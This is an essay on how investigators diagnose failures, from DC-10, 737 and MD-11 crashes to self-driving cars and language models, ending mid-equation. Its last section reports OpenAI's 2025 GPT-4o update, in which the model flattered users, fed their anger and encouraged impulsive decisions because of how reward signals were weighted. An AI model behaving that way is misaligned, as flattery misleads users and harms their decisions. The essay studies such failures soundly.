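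NASA's Langley Research Center put a model of the damaged aircraft in a wind tunnel, with the left engine missing, the front edge of the wing torn and the outer slats in. From the results, investigators calculated a stall speed of 159 knots for the left wing. With all slats out and all engines running, the DC-10 would have stalled at 124 knots. The squared ratio is

$$\left(\frac{124}{159}\right)^2 \approx 0.61$$

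so the left wing had lost about 39 percent of its maximum lift. This is approximate, partly because the aircraft was also about 13,500 pounds lighter without the engine and pylon, out of a takeoff weight of 379,000 pounds.

The same calculation gives the most lift that each wing could produce at the speeds that mattered, as a percentage of the lift it needed to hold up its half of the aircraft:

| Speed in knots | Left wing | Right wing |
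|---|---|---|
| 172, the highest speed reached | 117% | 192% |
| 159, when the roll began | 100% | 164% |
| 153, the procedure's target speed | 93% | 152% |

The crew had followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure. The procedure's target speed of 153 knots was 29 knots above the normal stall speed but 6 knots below the left wing's new stall speed. An instrument showed a target of 14 degrees nose up, and at that angle the aircraft slowed by about a knot per second. At 159 knots and 325 feet, the left wing stalled and dropped, while the right wing still had plenty of lift in reserve.

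The roll then made the aircraft harder to steer. With its wings level, it could fly straight at any speed above 128 knots, even without thrust on the left. With the left wing only 4 degrees down, that minimum rose to 159 knots, so the crew lost control of roll and direction at almost the same time.

The flight recorder did not capture the slats retracting, because it had stopped receiving their position a second before liftoff, when the engine tore away with its generator. The NTSB inferred the movement from the cut hydraulic lines and the aircraft's behaviour. It also checked other explanations. The lost thrust and the drag of the torn wing would not normally cause a loss of control, and a raised panel on the right wing showed that one of the damaged hydraulic systems had still been working.

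Thirteen pilots then flew about 70 takeoffs in a simulator programmed with the wind tunnel data. Whenever they copied flight 191's control movements, they lost control as its crew had. The roll always began at 159 knots, even when they raised the nose faster at takeoff or the slats retracted later. Engineers had already matched the wind tunnel data to the flight recorder, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The recoveries are more informative, because they show that the damaged aircraft could fly if it flew fast enough. Many pilots lowered the nose as soon as the roll began, gained speed and flew on. A pilot who ignored the instrument and held 163 knots could climb steadily.

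However, those pilots knew in advance what would happen. The real crew could not see the left wing from the cockpit, and the device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall had lost power. The NTSB agreed with the test pilots that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to recover.

The aerodynamic analysis does not explain why the engine came off, so for that the NTSB relied on fracture evidence and on mechanics' accounts of using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit eight weeks before the crash.

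### Why no earlier crash was needed

The damage to the DC-10 had changed the lift coefficient, which investigators could measure in a wind tunnel. The rest of the lift equation applies to any wing, damaged or not, and so do Newton's laws of motion. The investigators therefore did not need records of other DC-10s that had lost an engine and had the outer slats retract on one wing.

Engineers also compare Reynolds numbers to judge whether a measurement on a model will hold for a full-size aircraft, according to Tom Benson's NASA guide for beginners. The Reynolds number is the ratio of the forces due to the air's inertia to those due to its stickiness. The test represents the effects of stickiness properly if its Reynolds number is close to that of the flight, but the predicted lift will be wrong if the two are very different.

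Constants measured elsewhere therefore matter much more here than they did for blade 23, where the analysts could read the crack's growth directly from the fracture surface. An aircraft's path through the air leaves no such marks, so investigators need measured coefficients to turn a few recorded numbers into forces.

### From recorded motion to a rudder angle

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was approaching Colorado Springs in gusty wind when the Boeing 737 rolled to the right, pitched down and hit the ground almost vertically. All 25 people on board died. The NTSB investigated for 21 months but found no conclusive evidence of the cause (Flight Safety Foundation, *U.S. Report*, 1993).

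On 8 September 1994, another 737, USAir flight 427, rolled left near Pittsburgh and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. It had just flown through the wake of a Boeing 727, but wakes rarely bring down an airliner. Investigators suspected the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. Swinging the nose also makes one wing produce more lift than the other, so a large rudder movement rolls the aircraft. Below a certain speed, the pilots' roll controls cannot stop this roll. According to the NTSB, the flight recorder stored only 11 quantities and did not record the rudder's position.

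NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* (1999) describes two ways to calculate the missing position. Boeing worked backwards from the recorded motion. In a simplified form, with $\psi$ for the heading, $\Delta t$ for the time between readings and $I$ for the aircraft's resistance to turning, the calculation is

$$\ddot\psi \approx \frac{\psi_{t+\Delta t} - 2\psi_t + \psi_{t-\Delta t}}{(\Delta t)^2}, \qquad N = I\,\ddot\psi$$

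Engineers calculate the turning acceleration, $\ddot\psi$, from three successive headings, then use Newton's second law to find the turning moment, $N$, that caused it. They subtract the contributions of the engines, the wake and the rest of the aircraft, and use measured coefficients to find the rudder angle that would supply the remainder. The full calculation also covers roll, pitch and movement along the flight path.

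This method magnifies small errors. Flight 427's recorder recorded the heading once per second. If a single reading is half a degree too high, the acceleration calculated at that moment is wrong by one degree per second squared. Several smooth curves also fit the same readings, and each implies a different rudder movement.

The NTSB therefore worked forwards. Its staff guessed the control movements, ran them through a simulation of the 737, compared the resulting flight with the recording, and adjusted the guess until the two agreed. In the best match, the wake pushed the nose left, and about a second later the rudder swung about 12.5 degrees to the left, as far as its hydraulics could push it against the air, and stayed there. The simulated heading stayed within one degree of the recorded heading for the next eight seconds. Then the wings stalled, and the NTSB and Boeing stopped their analyses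 because the aerodynamic model was unreliable beyond that point.

Boeing's calculation also put the rudder hard to the left, and it fitted the recording about equally well. But Boeing proposed that a pilot had pressed the left pedal and held it down until the crash, while the NTSB suspected that a pilot had pressed the right pedal and the rudder had gone the wrong way. Aerodynamics cannot settle this disagreement, because a rudder at a given angle produces the same force whatever moved it there. The NTSB could match the recording whether it assumed that the pilot pushed the pedal with 400 pounds of force or about 70. Investigators had to test the machinery to find out what had moved the rudder.

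### Testing the valve

A 737 pilot's pedals work the rudder through a hydraulic valve with two slides, one inside the other. Their positions determine which way the fluid pushes the rudder. If the outer slide jams open, the inner one should move to oppose it and stop the rudder.

The valve from flight 427 survived the crash and passed its manufacturer's acceptance test several times. In August and October 1996, the NTSB ran 31 tests on this valve and a new one, chilling them and feeding in warmer hydraulic fluid. Both valves worked normally under simulated everyday conditions and with fluid as hot as a failed pump might make it. In the most extreme condition, staff cooled each valve to −40 °C and injected fluid at about 77 °C. The new valve still worked, but the one from flight 427 stuck, once for about five seconds, and it stuck again when they repeated the test.

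After these tests, in which nobody saw the rudder mechanism reverse, Boeing's engineers studied the data, ran tests of their own and found that it could. If the outer slide has jammed, a hard push on the pedal can bend the linkage inside the unit. The inner slide then travels past its intended stop and sends fluid the wrong way, so pressing the right pedal moves the rudder left.

To find out how easily this could happen, the NTSB used a tool to jam the outer slides of three units at different positions. One unit came from Eastwind Airlines flight 517, a 737 whose crew had regained control after it rolled and swung to the right near Richmond, Virginia, in June 1996. The table gives the smallest displacement of the jammed slide, as a percentage of its full travel, at which the rudder mechanism stalled or reversed.

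| Unit | Jammed in one direction | Jammed in the other |
|---|---|---|
| New unit | 38% | 54% |
| USAir 427 | 12% | 41% |
| Eastwind 517 | 17% | 30% |

All three units still worked normally if the command was slow enough, which may explain why a gentle check of the pedals would not reveal the fault. In a parked 737 with the slide jammed about a quarter of the way, a hard push made the pedal push back against the participant's foot, however hard he resisted, until he relaxed. With the slide jammed about halfway, the pedal kept moving even after he relaxed.

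These results show that the rudder could reverse, but not that it did on flight 427. The best-fitting simulation assumed a slide jammed at full travel. The test equipment could not reproduce that jam, so the rudder's force and speed at that position were Boeing's estimates. The valve also jammed only when the temperature difference between it and its fluid was far larger than normal. Even a valve that Boeing had chosen for its unusually tight fit needed a difference of about 80 °C, compared with only a few degrees on a test flight.

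The valve's condition did not settle the matter either. When investigators forced metal chips into the outer slide's ports, the chips left marks as they sheared. The valve from flight 427 had no such marks, which is evidence against a jam caused by a chip. But the jams caused by heat had left no marks, so an unmarked valve could still have jammed.

Most of the evidence against Boeing's explanation concerned the pilots' behavior. The wake had swung the nose left, and a pilot would normally correct that with the right pedal. Under Boeing's explanation, a pilot instead held full left rudder for at least ten seconds while the aircraft rolled left. The voice recorder picked up the first officer grunting just as the rudder would have reversed, and a speech expert thought he sounded as if he were straining against a control. Boeing replied that no evidence showed the rudder had moved without a command.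 The NTSB concluded that a jam and reversal were the most likely cause.

Eastwind 517 produced a similar dispute. The NTSB matched the flight's recording with a jammed valve. Boeing matched it with a fault in the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections, and a pilot pressing the right pedal. The pilots' union, ALPA, accepted that both explanations fit the recording but preferred the NTSB's because the rudder had to move at the speed a jammed valve would produce. Both parties had an interest in the outcome, ALPA in clearing the pilots and Boeing in clearing the valve.

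The evidence for a rudder reversal on United 585 is weaker still. Fire had damaged its valve too badly to test, so the NTSB's simulation used measurements from flight 427's valve. A reversed rudder matched the recording, but so did a steady roll to the right with the rudder centred, which a pilot or a rotating wind could have caused. Boeing also matched the recording with a rotating wind off the mountains. The NTSB nevertheless revised its report in 2001, after the work on the other two aircraft, and named a rudder reversal as the most likely cause. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that by then Boeing had redesigned and replaced the rudder control units on all 737s flown in the United States.

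In 1995 the NTSB had also asked regulators to require recorders that store more data. A record of the rudder's position would have removed much of the guesswork from the simulations, but it would not have shown whether a pilot or the valve had moved the rudder. A record of the pedals' position would not have shown this either, because the pedals move with the rudder in a reversal. To tell the two causes apart, investigators would have needed a record of how hard the pilot was pushing and on which pedal.

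## Where physical theory gives a wrong answer or none

In the 737 rudder cases, investigators had too few measurements. Boeing had better information before UPS flight 2976 crashed. It knew of broken bearings and a cracked engine mount, but its analysis of what the damage meant was wrong. On 4 November 2025 the aircraft, a three-engined MD-11 freighter, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine and pylon tore away. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), the aircraft flew for 22 seconds, got no higher than 29 feet and came down in an industrial area. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

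The NTSB had not published its final report by early December 2026, so there is no official cause yet. LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reported in November that the investigation was continuing, and the NTSB (2026) had said at the end of a public hearing in May that it hoped to finish by May 2027. But the laboratory findings, documents and sworn testimony already explain a good deal.

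### Two lugs and one bearing

A single joint fastens the rear of the MD-11's pylon to the wing. Two lugs, thick pieces of metal with a large hole in each, stand one behind the other at the top of the pylon. A steel bearing sits inside both holes, and a bolt through the bearing connects the lugs to the wing. The bearing is a ball inside a ring called a race. The ball can turn inside the race, so the joint can flex a little without straining the lugs.

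The designers used two lugs so that one could carry the load if the other broke, an arrangement known as fail-safe. Melanie Violette of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said at the hearing that people had expected a broken lug to be obvious enough for mechanics to notice while the other lug still held (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Years before UPS plane crash, similar flaws were recorded*, 2026).

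The race had a weak point, a quarter-inch groove for grease that ran around its inner surface and concentrated the stress at its edges.

### Ten broken bearings

Engineers had worried about this type of bearing for decades. McDonnell Douglas, which designed the MD-11 and merged with Boeing in 1997, called a broken race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin, according to the former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026). Guzzetti also said that American Airlines had taken the engine off to inspect this bearing on the DC-10 that later crashed as flight 191.

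Boeing received its first report of a broken bearing race on an MD-11 in 2002. The race had split in half and the forward lug had bent, which left a gap of 0.032 inch between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the mount at the next major overhaul. Aviation Week reports that investigators found no sign that the case went through Boeing's formal safety review.

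In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on an MD-11 that had made only 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to grind out. This time Boeing's safety board reviewed the case and decided it was "not a safety issue". Its analysis of the lug crack showed "practically no growth", and it expected one lug to hold if the other failed. It also relied on two types of visual inspection, each due every 60 months and staggered so that a mechanic would look at the joint every 30 months.

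Boeing understood why the races were breaking. It designed a new bearing without the groove and recommended it to operators in a May 2008 letter, but the letter did not mention the cracked lug. Boeing soon received three more reports, one of them about a joint with a 0.027-inch gap between its lugs. It updated the letter in 2011, again without mentioning lug damage, and told operators that a broken race would not endanger a flight. Operators could still install the old type of bearing as a replacement.

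Boeing then asked the FAA to let airlines delay the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. WTOP News' *NTSB* (2026) reports that the FAA agreed after a month's review without asking for more information. The table compares both limits with the flight counts at five earlier failures, which a former Boeing safety engineer gives in AVweb.

| Flights made | Event or limit |
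|---|---|
| 6,058 | Broken race and cracked lug, September 2007 |
| 8,515 | Broken race and bent lug, July 2002 |
| 8,663 | Broken race, August 2007 |
| 11,172 | Broken race, October 2008 |
| 13,650 | Broken race, February 2009 |
| 19,900 | Original limit for the first detailed lug inspection |
| 21,043 | Crash of flight 2976 |
| 29,260 | Limit after the FAA approved the change |

Under the original limit, mechanics would have had to inspect the lugs at least 1,143 flights before the crash. Nobody yet knows whether they would have found anything, because investigators have not published an estimate of when the cracks began. But even the latest of those five failures came at less than half the new limit.

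Altogether, the NTSB found ten earlier cases of broken races on other MD-11s, three of them since June 2020.

### What the laboratory found

The NTSB's laboratory examined flight 2976's race, which had broken into front and rear halves. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that began at the edge of the groove, all the way around the race, and grew outward. The cracks covered about 75 percent of the fracture surface, and the rest had failed from overstress.

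Each lug had broken in two places. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks at both breaks in the rear lug and at one of the two in the forward lug. The forward lug's other break was entirely due to overstress, so it may have been among the last to occur. Both lugs were already cracked, which matters because the fail-safe argument requires a sound lug to take over when the other breaks.

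The lead investigator, Chihoon Shin, described the likely sequence at the hearing, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps* (2026). The split race no longer spread the load evenly, so stress on the lugs rose until they cracked and broke, and the engine came off with its pylon.

This is a good diagnosis by the standards of the fan blade cases. The groove explains where the cracks in the race began, and the damage in the earlier cases supports the link between a broken race and damaged lugs. Boeing had seen such damage three times by 2009, yet it believed a bearing failure could not make the joint fail.

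### How Boeing and the FAA missed it

Boeing's most basic error was its model of how the load passes from one part to another. It treated the second lug as a backup, although both lugs received their load through the same bearing. The probability that both lugs are cracked is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where $A$ means that the forward lug has a serious crack, $B$ means that the rear one does, and $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ when $A$ is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lug has one chance in 1,000 of a serious crack. If the two crack independently, the chance that both are cracked is one in a million. But if half the time whatever cracks one lug also cracks the other, the chance is one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. A broken race is exactly the kind of shared cause that makes a backup less useful than it looks.

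The finding of "practically no growth" should also have raised doubts. Within 6,058 flights, the lug on the 2007 aircraft had developed a crack too large to grind out. Unless a single heavy load had opened the crack, it must have grown considerably. Because the Paris law is so sensitive to load, Boeing would have underestimated the growth if it assumed the load on a joint with an intact race instead of the load on the actual joint.

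Missing reports made the error harder to catch. Of the ten earlier cases, operators reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. Only two reached both, and one reached neither. FAA officials testified that four reports over many years would not have revealed a trend, and AVweb's *NTSB* adds that inconsistent names for the same part made trends harder to search for. Violette said that the 2007 lug crack never entered the formal review process, and that the decision might have been different if it had. However, Boeing knew about that crack, so better reporting to the FAA would have helped mainly by bringing in someone who might question Boeing's model.

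Boeing and the FAA also misclassified the risk. A principal structural element is a part that carries a significant share of the loads and could destroy the aircraft if it failed by fatigue. Boeing testified that the lugs were principal structural elements but the bearing was not. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness at the hearing said the bearing should be one too, because its failure could weaken the lugs. The former engineer who supplied the flight counts writes that the lugs were also in a lower category, which contradicts Boeing's testimony.

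The classification followed largely from the model. If a broken bearing cannot break a lug, it is reasonable to treat it as a maintenance problem and announce it in a service letter, which manufacturers use for routine information. UPS read both letters and decided it did not need to act. Its head of aircraft engineering, David Springer, testified that the letters made the problem sound "almost benign". The people who received later reports therefore already had a reason to think them unimportant.

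The failure was partly human error, but it also reflects a limit of the theory. The laws of fatigue were correct, and Boeing has used them since the crash to model the stress in the joint. An engineer could have put a split race on a test rig years earlier and measured the load on each lug. But a theory of parts only predicts how each part behaves under a given load, and someone still has to work out what load the neighbouring parts will impose. The mistake resembles the reaction missing from the Castle Bravo calculations.

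### Laws that hold only within a tested range

Many engineering laws are curves that people have fitted to test results. The Paris law is one, and engineers use another to estimate how long a part will last before it breaks:

$$N_f = A\,(\Delta\sigma)^{-k}$$

Here $N_f$ is the number of load cycles to failure and $\Delta\sigma$ is the range of stress in each cycle. Laboratories find the constants $A$ and $k$ by loading many specimens until they break. The same constants may not hold at a much higher stress, in salt air or with a rougher surface, so engineers trust the curve only for conditions like those in the tests. They also add safety margins, because apparently identical specimens can break after very different numbers of cycles.

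Even inside the tested range, the predicted life depends heavily on the stress. Suppose $k = 5$ and the curve predicts that a lug will last 29,260 flights. If the real stress is 37 percent higher than the engineer assumed, the life falls by a factor of $1.37^5 \approx 4.8$, to about 6,060 flights. An accurate curve can therefore give a badly wrong inspection date. These figures are illustrative, not Boeing's.

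Boeing justified the new inspection limit with a fatigue calculation based on data from the aircraft's original certification, around 1990. The calculation may have been valid for a lug with an intact race inside it. But by 2009 Boeing had evidence that races were breaking long before the limit, so some lugs were no longer in the condition the calculation assumed. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB chair, asked at the hearing why nobody had looked at those failures before extending the limit.

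In the 1950s, a fatigue test misled the makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, in a related way. Earlier overloading had made the cabin they tested unusually resistant to fatigue. Engineers can check whether a stress lies within the range of their tests, but it is harder to check for a condition that nobody thought to record, such as an earlier overload or a split ring hidden inside a joint.

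### Causes that leave little trace

Even with a correct theory, investigators sometimes cannot identify a cause because it leaves no distinctive mark. On 17 July 1996, TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island about 12 minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators recovered most of the aircraft from the sea and rebuilt a large part of it. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in the nearly empty tank between the wings. Air-conditioning equipment under the tank had warmed the fuel, and tests showed that the vapour could burn at the temperatures it had reached.

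The NTSB never established what ignited the vapour. It ruled out a bomb or missile partly because the wreckage had none of the pitting and curled metal that a high explosive leaves when it goes off close to a structure. It thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage into the fuel gauge wiring. But a spark of about a quarter of a millijoule, roughly the energy needed to lift a one-gram paper clip by an inch, can ignite fuel vapour. Such a small spark may leave no mark, and any mark it did leave would have had to survive an explosion, a fire and the sea.

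The incomplete diagnosis was still useful. Since 2008 the FAA has required many airliners to have systems that make the vapour in such tanks less flammable, usually by adding nitrogen. This protects the tank against any small spark, so engineers did not need to know the source of the spark on flight 800.

Cracks in newer composite materials, such as carbon fibres set in resin, are harder to interpret than cracks in metal. After the Louisville crash, the safety expert Anthony Brickhouse told AviationPros that investigators could study traditional metals to learn when a crack started and when the stress became too great. In a composite, a crack can run through the resin, break the fibres or separate the layers, and each leaves different marks. Fatigue often leaves only faint, scattered striations in the resin, or none, and fire can burn the resin away.

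Investigators can still diagnose some composite failures. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, lost its composite tail fin over New York and crashed, killing 265 people. The NTSB found overstress and no sign of fatigue where the fin had broken off. It also calculated the load on the fin from the flight recorder's data and tested similar attachment lugs to destruction. Together, these results supported the conclusion that the first officer's rudder movements had broken the fin. Without striations to count, investigators had to rely more on the aerodynamics and the tests.

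### Why the part broke and why the accident happened

The groove explains why the race on flight 2976 cracked, but not why the race was still in use. Boeing had offered a bearing without the groove for 17 years. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, Homendy (2026) reserved the first day for how companies report and assess defects, and the second for the pylon's design. A laboratory can examine a fracture, but investigators depend on letters, records and people's memories to learn why a company kept a part in service.

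UPS and Boeing disagree about those decisions. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that Boeing added an improved bearing inspection to the maintenance manual but never to the approved schedule that would have made it compulsory. UPS told the NTSB that it had relied on Boeing's assurance that existing inspections were enough. The company that inspected the aircraft said that UPS had required its mechanics to look for corrosion, not for signs of a broken bearing. All three companies have an interest in how the NTSB divides responsibility.

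Boeing's assumption of a visual inspection every 30 months also failed in practice. UPS allowed 72 months between the visual inspections, and mechanics had last done both kinds on the same day in October 2021, four years before the crash. They lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash, but that was a separate task.

Some of the missing evidence may never turn up. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case, and its witness Scott Hirsch could not explain why the company had sent some reports for formal review and not others. Investigators can learn from similar blades or bearings when part of a fracture surface is missing, but a lost reason for a decision is harder to recover because no law connects a manager's reasoning to the decision.

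The two kinds of cause combined in an earlier accident to a FedEx MD-10, a modernised DC-10, whose left landing gear collapsed at Fort Lauderdale in 2016. The NTSB traced the collapse to a fatigue crack that began at a corrosion pit where protective plating was missing. It could not determine how the plating had been lost, but it could explain why nobody had found the crack. The manufacturer recommended an overhaul every eight years, but FedEx used a nine-year interval, which it had taken over from the previous owner of its first DC-10s without any supporting analysis. The last overhaul was eight and a half years before the accident. When FedEx inspected the other landing gear in its fleet, it permanently removed 16 cylinders.

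The MD-11 repair also went ahead with some questions unanswered. UPS found broken bearing races on three of its other aircraft soon after the crash and retired the whole fleet. FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s on 10 May 2026, about six months after the accident, with more frequent inspections and new bearings that it must replace every 4,000 flights. That limit is about two-thirds of the lowest number of flights at which a race is known to have failed.

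Physical parts do have tested laws, then, but this helps less than it seems to. Once investigators had seen that a broken race could crack both lugs, inspectors knew what to look for on every other aircraft with the same joint, and Boeing could correct its model. The same laws were available in 2007 and did not prevent the crash. They may even have made the warnings easier to dismiss, because the people who read them had a calculation in which the joint held.

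## What investigators can establish when a trained network fails

Boeing's engineers calculated how the MD-11 joint would behave, and the calculation misled them. Investigators of a neural network have no such calculation, but they do have every weight. If the developer kept the right logs, they can also rerun the failure, change one thing, and see whether the failure still occurs.

### Replay and intervention

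To reproduce a language model's answer exactly, an investigator needs the model's weights, the same input, including any hidden instructions, the same software and the same random choices. The random choices matter because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software picks each one at random according to probabilities the model computes. Even the hardware can matter, because computers round numbers off, and a tiny difference can change which token is picked when two are close, which affects everything the model writes afterwards.

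Investigators often do without an exact copy. They restart the model from a chosen point in the record, let the random choices vary, and count how often the failure comes back. This is called resampling. If the model fails at a rate $p$ with the original record and $p'$ after one deliberate change, the effect of the change is

$$\Delta = p' - p$$

If deleting one sentence from the input lowers the failure rate from 80 percent to 5 percent, investigators can conclude that the sentence helped cause the failure without knowing what happened inside the network. They need many more runs to study rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$, so investigators need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 runs. A few runs without a failure after a repair are therefore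 weak evidence that the repair worked.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. A full investigation would go roughly like this:

1. Reproduce the failure and measure how often it happens.
2. Vary the input, for example by changing the drug or the patient's age, to find out what the failure depends on.
3. Run the same conversation on earlier versions of the model. If the March version gives a safe dose and the April version does not, the cause is among the things that changed in between.
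4. Search those changes for a suspect, such as a new batch of training data or a new way of scoring answers.
5. Retrain the model without the suspect and see whether the failure disappears.

The last step gives the best evidence about training, but it is expensive, and two training runs with the same recipe can differ by chance. Developers can save money by retraining from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

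### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, and put an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause.

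The NTSB also reconstructed what the software had done. It relied on Uber for this, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that the company supplied a playback of the sensor data. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go. It labelled the woman as follows:

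| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
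| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Because of several design rules, these labels led to a crash. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions in predicting its path, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

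The NTSB's figures allow a rough comparison of these rules. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to arrive. From 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the car would cover 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped, or 42 metres in all. It was about 48 metres away when the software first predicted that a "bicycle" would continue along the next lane. A correct prediction at that moment would have been just in time. Removing the one-second delay would have helped much less. Starting from no braking, 1.2 seconds at the permitted build-up takes off

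$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ metres per second,}$$

or about 8 mph.

Engineers had written these rules, so the NTSB could establish exactly what each one did. It did not explain why the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Developers of such systems rely on machine learning, and the NTSB calls identifying objects "a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system). In one passage it attributes the wrong label to her crossing away from a crosswalk, where the design made no allowance for pedestrians. But elsewhere it says the software could recognise pedestrians in such places and did not expect them to cross. That explains why the software predicted the wrong path for her, but not why it mislabelled her. Rerunning the recorded scene without the bicycle, or in daylight, might have shown what the label depended on.

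Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. By then Uber had changed several rules and continued developing the rest of the system, so the rerun could not show which change made the difference.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Investigators have published less about the software in Waymo's driverless taxis than the NTSB did about Uber's. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. This NTSB finding explains why the car set off again, but not why its software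 requested help. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, and it was still open in March.

The NTSB is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who had run into the road. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that according to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. Waymo's claim is about the car's performance and does not describe how the software worked.

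In the school bus cases, Waymo also appears to have repaired learned behaviour before it had worked out which inputs mattered. It finished a software update on 17 November 2025 and recalled the affected software the following month. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December the company was still discussing with Austin's school district how to collect data on different light patterns.

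In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after a software update meant to fix the problem, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have helped, since the number of incidents also depends on how many buses the cars meet and how carefully schools check their video. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

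### Three faults outside the network

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, all in the software around the network rather than in its weights.

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers, the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault was a wrong setting that gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

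The third fault was in the code that picks the next token. Anthropic's model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but some later steps used 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005 round to the same number. Two parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results. The engineers reproduced this bug in a short program, which gave the right answer when run on ordinary processors. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

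Such a precise diagnosis was possible because somebody could state what every line of that code was supposed to do, so a wrong result at one step showed that the step was faulty. Investigators can't check a single weight in a network this way, because it has no stated function to compare it with.

Even so, replay was unreliable because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behavior changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the suspect code there as a precaution. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read, so they could not examine some of the best evidence.

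### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days and then restored the previous version.

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more detailed explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

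A simplified version with two signals shows how this could happen. Let the total reward be

$$R = w\,r_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

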